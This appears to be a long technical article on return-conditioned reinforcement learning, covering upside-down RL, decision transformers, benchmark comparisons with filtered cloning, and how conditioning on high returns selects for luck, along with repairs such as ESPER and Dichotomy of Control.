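# Return-conditioned sequence models and the limits of conditioning predictors on success

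## Acting by predicting what a successful agent would do

Return conditioning turns a predictive model into an agent. The model learns from records of other agents to predict the next action, given everything that has happened so far. To make the model act, an engineer has it predict the next action on the assumption that the episode will end well. A program carries out that action, and the model then predicts the next one from the updated history, under the same assumption.

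Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a model able to predict a grandmaster's moves can also play chess, because a program can make whatever moves the model predicts. Return conditioning extends this idea to records that mix good play with bad and include hardly any at grandmaster level. Assuming a good outcome is meant to make the model predict the good play.

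Return conditioning is a method in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to make a series of decisions from rewards. In the standard version, described by Murphy (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning*, the goal is to find the rule for choosing actions that has the highest expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms estimate how much reward each action will bring, or gradually adjust the rule to increase the reward. Return conditioning instead uses ordinary supervised learning, the kind of training that teaches a network to label photographs, and this is much of its appeal. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) observe in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that supervised learning tends to be stable and to improve with more data and computing power, while deep reinforcement learning has a reputation for fragile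 results that other researchers struggle to replicate.

### A courier with two parcels

In a small game, a courier leaves a depot to deliver one parcel to a shop and then another to a school. On each leg, the courier takes either the road or the footpath, and each parcel that arrives on time earns one point. The courier's position and remaining parcels make up the *state*, the choice of route is the *action*, and the point is the *reward*.

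A courier's record for one day might read "depot, road, 1 point; shop, footpath, 0 points." A record like this, which lists the states, actions and rewards of one episode in order, is a *trajectory*. The sum of its rewards is the *return*, here 1. The *return-to-go* is the sum of the rewards still to come, which was 1 when the courier left the depot and 0 when the courier left the shop.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the footpath" is a policy, and so is "take the road nine times in ten". The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the recorded data, and it need not belong to any single agent. If nine couriers always take the road and a tenth always walks, their pooled records show the road on 90 percent of trips, though no courier chose at random. In such a mixture, a courier's earlier choices help identify the courier. Russo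 (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the state may then have to include the whole history of the episode.

A learner often has only recorded data to work from. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) studies this setting, known as *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the learner receives a fixed set of trajectories from arbitrary policies and cannot try out actions of its own. Plain imitation of a dataset of courier records would reproduce the average courier, including the bad days. The forum essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* gives a similar example from video games. An unconditioned model of human play mimics typical human play, but when conditioned on a high score, it plays like a human who gets a high score.

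Traffic makes the courier's world a *stochastic environment*, in which the same action in the same state can lead to different results. If each route always took the same number of minutes, the environment would be *deterministic*. Russo points out that text generation by a language model is deterministic in this sense. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the token is added to the end of the text.

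### The formula

Now put the courier at the shop, with one parcel left. The return-to-go can only be 1 or 0, so asking for a return of 1 amounts to asking for success. With a number as the target, the procedure is return conditioning; with a yes-or-no outcome, it is success conditioning. Here they coincide, and one formula covers both:

P(action | state, success) = P(action | state) × P(success | state, action) ÷ P(success | state)

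The *conditioned policy* chooses each action with the probability that it was taken, given the state and given that the episode succeeded. That probability equals the behaviour policy's probability of the action, multiplied by the chance of success after that action and divided by the overall chance of success from that state.

The formula is Bayes' rule. The chance that the courier takes the footpath and succeeds is the chance of taking the footpath times the chance of succeeding on it. It is also the overall chance of success times the share of successes in which the courier took the footpath. Setting these products equal and dividing by the overall chance of success gives the formula. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive it for a numerical return, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) derives it for a yes-or-no outcome. Russo states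 the resulting rule as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeeded".

Suppose the dataset holds 1,000 trips from the shop to the school. The courier took the road on 900 of them and arrived on time on 360, or 40 percent. The courier took the footpath on the other 100 and arrived on time on 80, or 80 percent. Overall, 440 trips succeeded, or 44 percent. The formula gives 0.10 × 0.80 ÷ 0.44, about 0.18, for the footpath and 0.90 × 0.40 ÷ 0.44, about 0.82, for the road. Counting gives the same answer, since 80 of the 440 successful trips went by footpath.

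The footpath is twice as reliable as the road, but the conditioned policy still takes the road on four trips out of five. It arrives on time on about 47 percent of trips, compared with 44 percent for the couriers in the data and 80 percent for a courier who always takes the footpath. Choosing the most probable action every time, instead of sampling, lowers the rate to 40 percent because the policy then always takes the road.

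The formula describes a perfect predictor, one with unlimited data and enough capacity to fit them, which a trained network only approximates. In the formula, "the chance of success after that action" means the chance when the behaviour policy makes all the later choices. This makes no difference at the shop, where there are no later choices. At the depot there is another leg to come, so the chance of success assigned to the first choice depends on how the recorded couriers went on to handle the second.

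### How common the action was, and how well it predicts success

An action's probability given success depends on how common the action was in the data and on the ratio in the formula, which is the chance of success after taking the action divided by the average chance of success. That ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.8, for the footpath and about 0.9 for the road. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of ratio to measure how relevant an action was to an outcome. If an action has no bearing on the outcome, the ratio is 1 and the action's probability stays the same. The probability rises if the action helps and falls if it hurts.

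Which of the two pressures is stronger depends on how much the actions' success rates differ. In the table, the footpath always accounts for 10 percent of recorded trips, and 80 percent of those trips arrive on time. Only the road's on-time rate varies.

| Road trips on time | Conditioned policy takes the footpath | Policy with the best expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | either route |
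| 40% | 18% | always the footpath |
| 10% | 47% | always the footpath |
| 1% | 90% | always the footpath |
| 0% | 100% | always the footpath |

If the road works nearly as well as the footpath, the conditioned policy stays close to the habitual behavior. But it mostly chooses the rarely used footpath if the road almost never works, because nearly everyone who succeeded took it.

A predictor conditioned on success can also copy a pointless action simply because the action is common. In the discussion below the forum essay *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, a commenter imagines a game in which 99 percent of players begin by slapping a button that brings no benefit and has a 1 percent chance of destroying them. If half the survivors go on to win, and half of those who never touched the button do too, then 98.99 percent of the winners slapped it. A predictor that has learned these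 records perfectly will correctly predict that winners almost always slap the button, so it will almost always slap it too.

An action that never occurs in the data has probability zero, and it stays at zero because conditioning on success only multiplies that probability by a factor. If there were also a tunnel that always got couriers to the school on time, but no courier had ever tried it, the conditioned policy would never use it. Brun and Sun prove that this holds however many times the update is repeated. They write the update more generally, as the old probability times the action's expected reward divided by the state's expected reward. This form also handles graded rewards, although the result is then no longer literally the probability of an action given an outcome.

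### A distribution and an optimizer

From here on, *optimizer* means a system that picks the action with the best expected result, however rare that action was in the data. Murphy's optimal policy fits this definition because it maximizes expected reward, regardless of how earlier agents behaved. An optimizer's builder may use old records to estimate how reliable each route is. Once those estimates are made, the optimizer takes the footpath every time, even though the records contain 900 road trips and only 100 footpath trips.

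A predictor conditioned on success gives a probability distribution over the actions that successful agents in the data took. An action's probability depends on how often agents in the data took it overall, as well as on how likely it was to lead to success. As Douglas and colleagues note, the conditioned policy is therefore not necessarily the one most likely to reach the goal.

A *quantilizer* is an intermediate case, which samples from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by score. With *q* set at 44 percent, the share of the courier's trips that succeeded, it takes the footpath about 23 percent of the time, against 18 percent for the conditioned policy. The difference comes from traffic. The quantilizer ranks routes by their average reliability, while conditioning selects trips by how they happened to turn out. *Safety considerations for online generative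 modeling* places several ways of asking for a high score on such a scale. A fixed target score gives something like a satisficer, an agent that accepts any good enough result. A target at, say, the 95th percentile of past scores gives a version of a quantilizer. Weighting outcomes exponentially by their reward comes much closer to an optimizer, since a large enough reward can offset almost any outcome's rarity.

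A predictor conditioned on success can sometimes act like an agent that pursues success. Chen and colleagues made the strong claim in their abstract that their model "simply outputs the optimal actions", and one of their examples shows how that can happen. They trained a model on random walks through a small network of points, with a penalty of one for each step taken before reaching the goal. When conditioned on the highest possible return, the model produced shortest paths, even though it had trained only on random walks. The bottom row of the table explains why. In a deterministic network, no detour can end with the best possible return, so the chance of success after a wasteful move is zero, no matter how common such moves were in the training data.

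The argument fails without determinism. Some of the 360 punctual road trips were on time because traffic was light, and a courier who copies the choice of road won't necessarily get the same traffic. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) warn in *You Can't Count on Luck* that conditioning on a return can fail dramatically for this reason.

### Where the idea came from

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed feeding rewards in as commands, of the form "get so much reward within so much time", instead of predicting them. The report appeared in December 2019 and lists drafts going back to December 2017. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) supplied the first experiments in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Also in December 2019, Kumar, Peng and Levine published a closely related algorithm in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, which they describe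 as concurrent work. They point out that a mediocre trajectory, though a poor example of how to get a high return, is a perfect example of how to get the return it got, so every trajectory is useful for training. They also acknowledged that a significant gap remained between their method and the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues brought the approach to a wide audience with the decision transformer, which applied the network architecture behind language models to fixed datasets of trajectories. A year later, Brandfonbrener and colleagues grouped these methods under the name "return-conditioned supervised learning" and worked out when the methods find the best policy, which the earlier papers had not established theoretically.

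*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes conditioning on a target reward as a widely used strategy. Russo finds the same principle under other names in the training of language models, where developers sample many answers from a model, keep those that meet some standard, and train the model further on those.

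## How upside-down reinforcement learning and decision transformers are trained and run

Counting trips, as in the courier example, works when states and returns repeat. A walking robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so its records rarely contain matching cases to count. Upside-down reinforcement learning and the decision transformer replace the count with a neural network, which estimates the probability of each action from similar cases. The two methods differ mainly in where the data come from and in how much of the past the network receives.

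### Upside-down reinforcement learning

In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the network takes the current state and a *command*, which consists of a desired return and a desired horizon (the number of steps in which to earn it). The network outputs a probability for each action.

The horizon matters because the same return can require different actions over different lengths of time. In an illustrative four-state game from Srivastava and colleagues, one opening move earns 2 points, but the next step loses 1. Another opening move earns 1 point and ends the game. An agent asked for 1 point in one step should therefore choose the move that ends the game, while an agent asked for 1 point in two steps should choose the move that earns 2 points.

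To make training examples, the program relabels old episodes with what they achieved. It picks a step in a past episode and adds up the rewards from there to the end. That sum and the number of remaining steps become the command, and the action the agent took at that step becomes the correct answer. If the original command was for 200 points but the agent earned only 35 in its last 60 steps, the episode still supplies a correct example of earning 35 points in 60 steps. Training then reduces the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct action.

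Srivastava and colleagues had the agent gather its own data, in a loop:

1. The agent acts at random for 30 to 50 episodes, which go into a memory.
2. The network trains on relabelled examples from the memory.
3. The program sets new commands from the best episodes in the memory. The desired horizon is their average length. The desired return is a random number between their average return and one standard deviation above it.
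4. The agent follows such commands for 20 episodes. The memory keeps only the best episodes so far, between 50 and 600 of them depending on the task, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The program updates the command after every action by subtracting the reward just received from the desired return and one step from the horizon. After a reward of 5, "200 points in 100 steps" becomes "195 points in 99 steps". A similar method by Kumar and colleagues labelled its training data with the reward still to come, but held the target constant while the agent acted. Srivastava and colleagues point out that this pairs late states with high targets that never accompanied them in training.

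A network can reach a fairly low loss while ignoring the command, especially early in training, when the episodes in memory resemble one another. Joining the command to the state gave very inconsistent results. Srivastava and colleagues got more reliable results from layers in which the command multiplies the signals from the state, which makes the command harder to ignore.

The researchers ran each final comparison 20 times. Every method solved Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, though one of the two standard algorithms learned faster and finished with a higher score. Upside-down reinforcement learning clearly beat both at dodging fireballs in a video game. It also did well on a swimming robot but was slow to learn to balance a double pendulum. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of the episode, the standard algorithms became unstable, learned very slowly or failed,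 while upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance.

### The decision transformer

Chen and colleagues trained their network on a fixed dataset and gave it a stretch of history instead of a single state. The network is a transformer, which takes a sequence of items called tokens and uses a mechanism called attention to weight the earlier tokens in each prediction. Each step of a trajectory supplies three tokens: the return-to-go, the state and the action.

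Give the courier a third parcel, for a library beyond the school. One day the courier takes the road to the shop and arrives on time, takes the footpath to the school and arrives late, then takes the road to the library and arrives on time. The rewards are 1, 0 and 1, so the returns-to-go are 2, 1 and 1, and the sequence is:

2, depot, road, 1, shop, footpath, 1, school, road

During training, the network predicts each action from what came before it. For example, it predicts "road" from "2, depot", then "footpath" from "2, depot, road, 1, shop". The loss is cross-entropy when the actions are separate choices and mean squared error when they are continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Its input includes only the most recent steps, 20 for the running robots and 30 or 50 for the Atari games.

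To run the model, an engineer supplies a target return and the starting state, say "3, depot". If the network produces "footpath" and the parcel arrives on time, the program subtracts the point earned from the target, and the sequence becomes "3, depot, footpath, 2, shop". If the next parcel is late, the target stays at 2 with only one parcel left, but no recorded courier earned 2 points from one parcel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a target far above anything in the data as a request to extrapolate, and notes that the training objective does not constrain the result. Srivastava and colleagues capped the desired return at the most the environment can yield, but that cap would not help here, since a whole day can yield 3 and the cap would therefore allow a target of 2.

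The subtraction makes each new action depend on what has happened so far, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls closed-loop control. However, it may be enough to give the model only the latest return-to-go. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) finds the older ones largely redundant and removes them from the sequence, which shortens it by a third.

Someone still has to choose the first target return. If it is too low, the agent may imitate mediocre trajectories, and if it is too high, it falls outside the range of returns in the data. Chen and colleagues based most of their robot targets on expert performance, but used half the expert level for one robot whose datasets contained lower returns. For the Atari games, they used either about the highest return in the dataset or about five times that.

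### Searching over predicted futures

Janner, Li and Levine (2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. It appeared at the same time as the Decision Transformer and is also a transformer trained on trajectories, but it predicts states, rewards and returns-to-go as well as actions. It chooses actions by beam search. The program generates many possible continuations, keeps the few with the highest sum of predicted rewards along the way and predicted return-to-go at the end, then extends those and repeats.

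Janner and colleagues describe the result as a simple kind of planning with a learned model. The search maximizes reward, whereas a decision transformer takes reward as an input that the engineer sets. This makes the Trajectory Transformer much closer to an optimizer, since it picks the highest-scoring candidate even if that candidate was less common than the others. The data still limit its choices, because the candidates come from the model's predictions of likely behavior. Janner and colleagues argue that this keeps the search away from unfamiliar actions, where a learned model's errors are easiest to exploit.

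### The original results

Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with conservative Q-learning, then a leading offline method, which deliberately errs on the low side when estimating the value of each action. They also tested *behaviour cloning*, which imitates all the trajectories in a dataset, and a variant that imitates only the best ones.

The Atari data consisted of 500,000 steps from another agent's training history, 1 percent of the full record. The robot data came from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Its "medium" datasets record a policy that scores about a third as high as an expert, its "medium-replay" datasets record an agent's training up to that level, and its "medium-expert" datasets mix medium and expert behavior. In the key-to-door task, an agent must pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and reach a door in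 a third. It earns a reward at the door only if it took the key. All the training data for this task came from random actions.

In the table, a score of 100 is the level of a professional player in the Atari games and of an expert policy in D4RL. The last column gives results for behavior cloning on the best 10 percent of the data or, in the key-to-door task, on the successful episodes.

| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Cloning everything | Cloning the best |
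|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| D4RL, eight medium and medium-replay datasets | 56.1 | 43.5 | 39.5 | 56.7 |
| Key-to-door, 1,000 episodes | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% | 69.9% |
| Key-to-door, 10,000 episodes | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |

In the key-to-door task, Q-learning has to pass the value of reaching the door back through every step to the moment of picking up the key, and it mostly failed over that distance. Conditioning on the outcome links the two events directly. Imitating only the successful episodes also links them directly, and it worked just as well.

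Imitating the best trajectories also matched the decision transformer on the robot tasks. According to an explanation published by AIhub, the D4RL locomotion datasets contain some complete trajectories that perform well, so a method can succeed by picking those out. The same baseline did badly on Atari, apparently because a tenth of an already small dataset was too little to learn from. The decision transformer seems to have learned something useful from the poor Atari trajectories too. Chen and colleagues add that the baseline isn't quite a practical method, since finding the best percentage to keep requires trials in the environment.

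Later results weakened the decision transformer's reported advantage over Q-learning. Chen and colleagues reported averages across nine locomotion datasets of 74.7 for the decision transformer and 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, taking the second figure from the Q-learning paper. When Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reran conservative Q-learning on a corrected version of the data for *RvS*, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine tasks.

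### Taking out the transformer

In RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a small feed-forward network that has two layers of 1,024 units and no attention or memory. The network takes as input the current state and a desired outcome, which is either the average reward over the rest of the episode or a goal, such as a location in a maze.

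Over twelve locomotion datasets, including three of random behavior, the return-conditioned network averaged 54.7 and the decision transformer 57.0. Emmons and colleagues also cloned only the top 10 percent of trajectories, without conditioning, and scored 56.2, against 39.6 for cloning all of them. On these tasks, the gain seems to come from favoring good trajectories, and conditioning is only one way to do that. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* is therefore half right in concluding that return conditioning, and not the transformer, makes the method work.

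The choice of outcome to condition on affected performance much more than the architecture did. In a set of mazes for a four-legged robot, the network averaged 25.6 when conditioned on return and 53.5 when conditioned on the goal's location. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to complete several chores, it scored 1.0 when conditioned on return and 54.0 when conditioned on the goal. Conditioning on a goal, though, requires the engineer to know what the reward is for. Network size and measures against overfitting also mattered, but predictive accuracy was a poor guide to choosing them. In the kitchen, networks with nearly the same error on held-out data differed in achieved return by a factor of up to 1.4.

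The history does seem to matter in Atari games, which were not among these tasks. When Chen and colleagues cut their model's context to a single step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. They suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which policy in the data it is continuing.

### The 2025 reassessment

In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Bhargava and colleagues favored decision transformers for tasks with sparse rewards, where feedback comes only at the end. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Omori, Dong and Ross repeated those sparse-reward comparisons and added a baseline that clones only the best trajectories.

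For the locomotion tasks, each trajectory's whole return was moved to its last step, and the top 10 percent of trajectories were kept. Filtered cloning averaged 78.2, the decision transformer 75.4, and conservative Q-learning 40.8. Filtered cloning beat the decision transformer on seven of the nine datasets. On two robot-arm tasks, where an episode either succeeds or fails, filtered cloning succeeded 89 percent of the time and the decision transformer 86 percent. The decision transformer took about three times as long to train and had about twice as many parameters.

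These margins are small. The spread between repeated runs was about 6 points on the locomotion average, so the results are better evidence of a tie than of a win for filtering. Theory also predicts a tie, because when the outcome is yes or no, conditioning on success and imitating only the successes define the same policy. Omori and colleagues similarly argue that with such rewards, the return-to-go only marks which trajectories are good and which are bad. Any difference in score then comes from how well each network learns that policy from limited data.

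It is less clear whether the failed trajectories help with that learning. A decision transformer trained only on the filtered data did worse on the locomotion tasks, at 72.9, but better on the robot arm, at 91 percent. Omori and colleagues extend their doubts to tasks with frequent rewards by citing earlier work, without running new experiments. They did not test Atari, where cloning the best trajectories had failed badly.

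### How closely achieved return follows the request

Unlike filtered cloning, which produces one policy, a return-conditioned model is supposed to produce a different policy for each target return. Early results were encouraging. Srivastava and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.98 between desired and obtained returns for one Lunar Lander agent. Chen and colleagues found a high correlation on every task they plotted, and in Seaquest their model sometimes exceeded the best return in its training data when given a target above that return.

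An agent's return doesn't reliably rise with its target. Another of Srivastava and colleagues' agents, trained on the version of Lunar Lander with delayed rewards, scored above 200 for most targets, high or low. It differed only in its random training seed from an agent whose returns did follow the target. Emmons and colleagues tested their network on a walking robot, using data from one medium policy and one expert. The network could imitate either policy but nothing in between. A target of 100 produced a return of 70, and a target of 110 produced 105.

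In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) examined why decision transformers miss their target returns. Attention weights add up to one, and in a model controlling a four-legged robot, most of the weight went to the state tokens, leaving little for the return. The robot kept earning reward at much the same rate after reaching its target, so it overshot every target they tried. They also measured the average miss on a scale where the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100, with all targets inside the range of the data. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the miss was 7 points on the varied medium-replay data but 37 on the medium data, which come from a single policy and so offer few distinct levels of performance to learn.

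Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, varied the target return across the benchmark's range and found a typical error of 21.4 points over nine locomotion datasets. On HalfCheetah, the achieved return hardly changed with the target. Even with the medium-replay data, the error there was 31 points, far more than Tanaka and colleagues had measured. The difference probably arose because the wider range included returns that the dataset lacks.

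Training a decision transformer to prefer actions with high estimated value raises its score but makes it follow the target return less closely. Yang and Zhang tested two such methods, which had errors of 34.2 and 32.8 points because they tended towards high-value actions whatever the target. Yang and Zhang instead used the value estimates to penalize the network whenever a higher target led to an action with a lower estimated value. This cut the average error to 9.0 points and gave the highest total score of the methods they compared, but it requires a learned value function, which the original decision transformer does not.

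## How conditioning on high returns selects for luck, and the repairs

Most of these results come from robot simulators and Atari games that are deterministic or nearly so. Paster and colleagues argue that this hides how poorly return conditioning works when outcomes depend on luck, which plays a larger part in tasks such as driving or conversation. They demonstrate the problem with a game small enough to solve by hand.

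### A game with two gambles

The agent chooses once among three actions. A large gamble gains 5 or loses 15 with equal probability, so it loses 5 on average. A small gamble gains 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, so it loses 2.5 on average. A safe action always gains 1. The training data come from a behaviour policy that takes each action a third of the time and loses about 2.17 per play on average.

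The best policy always takes the safe action, but conditioning a perfect predictor on a return of 1 does not produce that policy. Suppose the data contain 600 plays, 200 of each action. The safe action earned 1 all 200 times, and the small gamble earned 1 about 100 times. Small gambles therefore make up a third of the plays that earned 1, so the conditioned policy takes the small gamble a third of the time. Its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1, or about −0.17. The table repeats this calculation for every return in the data.

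| Return requested | Recorded plays that earned it | What the conditioned policy does | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 large gambles | always the large gamble | −5.0 |
| 1 | 200 safe actions, 100 small gambles | safe action two times in three, otherwise the small gamble | −0.17 |
| −6 | 100 small gambles | always the small gamble | −2.5 |
| −15 | 100 large gambles | always the large gamble | −5.0 |

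Conditioning on the best return in the data gives the same policy as conditioning on the worst, because only the large gamble ever produced either return. That policy loses more than twice as much as the behaviour policy.

Always taking the most probable action would fix the request for 1, where the safe action is twice as probable as the small gamble, but not the request for 5. Even the fix for 1 depends on how often the recorded agents chose each action. If they had played the small gamble more than twice as often as the safe action, the small gamble would be the most probable choice.

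More data won't help either, because it only brings the small gamble's share closer to one third. When Paster and colleagues trained agents on varying amounts of data, the return-conditioned agent did not improve with more.

An agent that asks for 5 here does worse on average than its data, whereas the courier who kept to the unreliable road still did slightly better than the couriers in the data. Asking for 5 raises the chance of receiving 5 from one in six to one in two, but it lowers the average return because the request does not account for the size of the losses. Russo traces such failures to a mismatch between the success criterion and the measure used to judge the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly describes a policy that favors actions with a high upper tail of returns over actions with a high average.

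### Why the selected records mislead

The small gamble loses half the time in the full data but never among the plays that earned 1, because selecting on the return removes every loss. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could generate this set of plays in the real game, so it makes no sense to treat them as an expert's demonstrations. The conditioned policy copies the actions of agents who won, but the environment then draws the result again at its usual odds.

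Their Theorem 2.1 makes the point general. A *goal* here is any fact that a program can compute from a trajectory, such as its return or its final state. A goal is *consistently achievable* if the policy conditioned on it reaches it every time. The theorem assumes a perfect predictor that sees the whole history. It states that a goal found in the data is consistently achievable exactly when, at every step,

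P(next state | history, action, goal) = P(next state | history, action)

Knowing that a trajectory reached the goal must not make the environment's responses to the agent's actions any easier to predict. The small gamble fails this test because its chance of winning rises from one half to certainty once we know the return is 1.

We can see why the condition is enough by writing the probability of a whole trajectory as the product, over its steps, of the probabilities of the agent's action and the environment's response. Among the records that reached the goal, both probabilities are conditional on the goal. The conditioned policy learned its action probabilities from those records, so they are the same, but the responses follow the environment's true odds. If the goal carries no information about the responses, the two products are equal for every trajectory. The policy then produces the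 same mix of trajectories as the selected records, all of which reached the goal.

A deterministic environment always passes, because each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. In a stochastic environment, returns and final states tend to fail because they usually depend partly on chance.

The theorem also states the converse, that a consistently achievable goal must satisfy the equation, but this is too strong. Suppose that rain begins on half of all days after the courier sets out. The footpath is always punctual and the road never is, but the recorded couriers took the footpath on 90 percent of dry days and 10 percent of wet ones. Nine in ten punctual trips then happened on dry days, so punctuality is correlated with the weather and violates the equation. A model conditioned on punctuality still takes the footpath in any weather and always arrives on time. The goal only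 has to allow every response that the environment can actually give. A return of 1 rules out the small gamble's loss, so it fails this weaker condition too.

### The same optimism in control as inference

A related problem had already appeared in *control as inference*, which treats choosing actions as reasoning from evidence. It assumes that every step of an episode went well and infers which actions were probably taken. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a version in which the probability that a step went well grows exponentially with its reward. This works sensibly in a deterministic environment, where trajectories with higher total reward become exponentially more probable.

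In a stochastic environment, the value of an action comes out as

Q(state, action) = reward + log E[exp V(next state)]

where V is the value of a state and E is the average over the possible next states. The usual formula in reinforcement learning adds the plain average, E[V(next state)]. Taking exponentials before averaging lets a very good outcome outweigh a probable and terrible one. Levine observes that an agent following these values may take extreme risks as long as a high reward has some chance of occurring.

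In the gambling game, the formula assigns the large gamble a value of log(½e⁵ + ½e⁻¹⁵), or about 4.3, although its true average is −5. It assigns 0.3 to the small gamble and 1 to the safe action. If all three actions start equally probable, the policy takes the large gamble about 95 percent of the time and loses roughly 4.7 per play. Weighting outcomes exponentially brings a predictor closer to an optimizer, but in a game of chance it optimizes for the lucky outcome.

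Levine's diagnosis resembles that of Paster and colleagues. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, as if the agent had some control over both. Murphy illustrates the bias with a lottery. Everyone who won had bought a ticket, so an agent that conditions on winning will buy one.

Levine's remedy uses *variational inference*, which searches a restricted family of distributions for the one closest to a target. Every distribution in this family keeps the starting state and the environment's responses at their true probabilities, so only the policy can change. The best policy in the family maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the value formula becomes a plain average again. In the gambling game, the three actions then have values of −5, −2.5 and 1. The policy takes the safe action about 97 percent of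 the time and earns about 0.88 per play. It still gambles occasionally because of the bonus for randomness, which matters less as the rewards grow.

This remedy is dynamic programming, which return conditioning was meant to avoid. It works backwards from later states to earlier ones, averaging over the environment's true responses at each step. The repairs to return conditioning are also meant to separate actions from luck, but they start from recorded trajectories.

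### Grouping trajectories to average out luck

Paster and colleagues' own repair, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of similar trajectories. (The name is short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations".) The difficulty lies in deciding which trajectories count as similar. Grouping winners with winners would preserve the luck, so the groups must reflect what the agents did and nothing about how chance treated them. ESPER learns such groups in the first of three phases:

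1. A clustering network reads each trajectory and gives it a label. A second network uses the label to help predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to help predict the environment's next states. The clustering network learns to choose labels that help the second network and hinder the third.
2. Another network learns the average return of the trajectories that share a label.
3. A policy network learns to predict actions as a decision transformer does, but from the state and this average return.

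The first phase is *adversarial*, meaning that two networks train against each other. The state predictor learns to exploit any information about luck in the labels, and the clustering network changes the labels to remove it. Giving every trajectory the same label would remove all such information, but the labels would then carry no information about the agent's behavior either. To prevent this, the labels must also help predict actions.

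In the gambling game, the label "won the small gamble" would give the state predictor information about the outcome beyond the action taken. The ideal labels therefore identify only the action, as in "took the small gamble". The three actions have average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1, so a target return of 1 now matches only the safe action. A return of 5 is not an available target because no action averages 5.

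Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this game and two harder ones. In Connect Four, the opponent usually played optimally but had a 20 percent chance of not using the rightmost column. Some wins in such data depend on the opponent's failure to block. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the agent won by making a tile worth 128. The table shows each method's best performance, on a scale where the best possible policy averages 1.

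| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling result for return conditioning fits the predicted −0.17, given a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs. In Connect Four, the return-conditioned agent sometimes played as if the opponent would make a mistake. It still beat conservative Q-learning, so sensitivity to luck doesn't make return conditioning the worst choice for every stochastic task. ESPER's lead of 0.11 over conservative Q-learning in 2048 is less certain, because the standard deviations across the three runs were 0.06 and 0.09.

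ESPER reintroduces a value estimate, since a group's average return is the value of the behavior the group represents. But this estimate is a simple average of recorded returns and requires no dynamic programming. The environment's response is harder to estimate. If the state predictor is too weak to detect traces of luck, they can remain in the labels. A few lucky trajectories can also still raise the average of a small group.

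### Limiting what the condition can reveal

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER does not guard against luck in the rewards themselves, since its adversary predicts only the next state. They also object that ESPER conditions the policy only on average return, so the policy cannot distinguish groups of trajectories that have the same average but very different behavior, and may mix them.

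A third objection concerns policies without memory. Suppose an agent turns left or right twice, and the data contain all four combinations equally often. One label covers left-left and right-right, and another covers the two mixed routes. Nothing here depends on chance, so the labels contain no information about luck. But if the policy sees only the label and the current position, and the position doesn't record the first turn, it chooses each turn at random. Half the time it takes a route with the other label. Yang and colleagues use this example to disprove a version of Theorem 2.1 for policies without memory. The version given above still holds because its policy sees the earlier turn.

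Their alternative, Dichotomy of Control, is named after the Stoic distinction between what people can and cannot control. It conditions the policy on a learned code that summarizes the trajectory's future. The code may carry information about the agent's future actions, but given the history and the current action, it must have zero *mutual information* with the next reward and with the next state. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

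Earlier methods also used learned codes, but they limited all information about the future equally. According to Yang and colleagues, no setting of this limit works well, because a strict limit removes the differences in behavior that the code is meant to capture, while a loose one lets the code include information about luck.

To enforce the narrower limit, the program trains a scoring network to distinguish the reward and next state that actually followed an action from others drawn at random from the data. The more the code helps with this task, the more information about luck it must contain, and the larger the penalty on the network that produces the codes.

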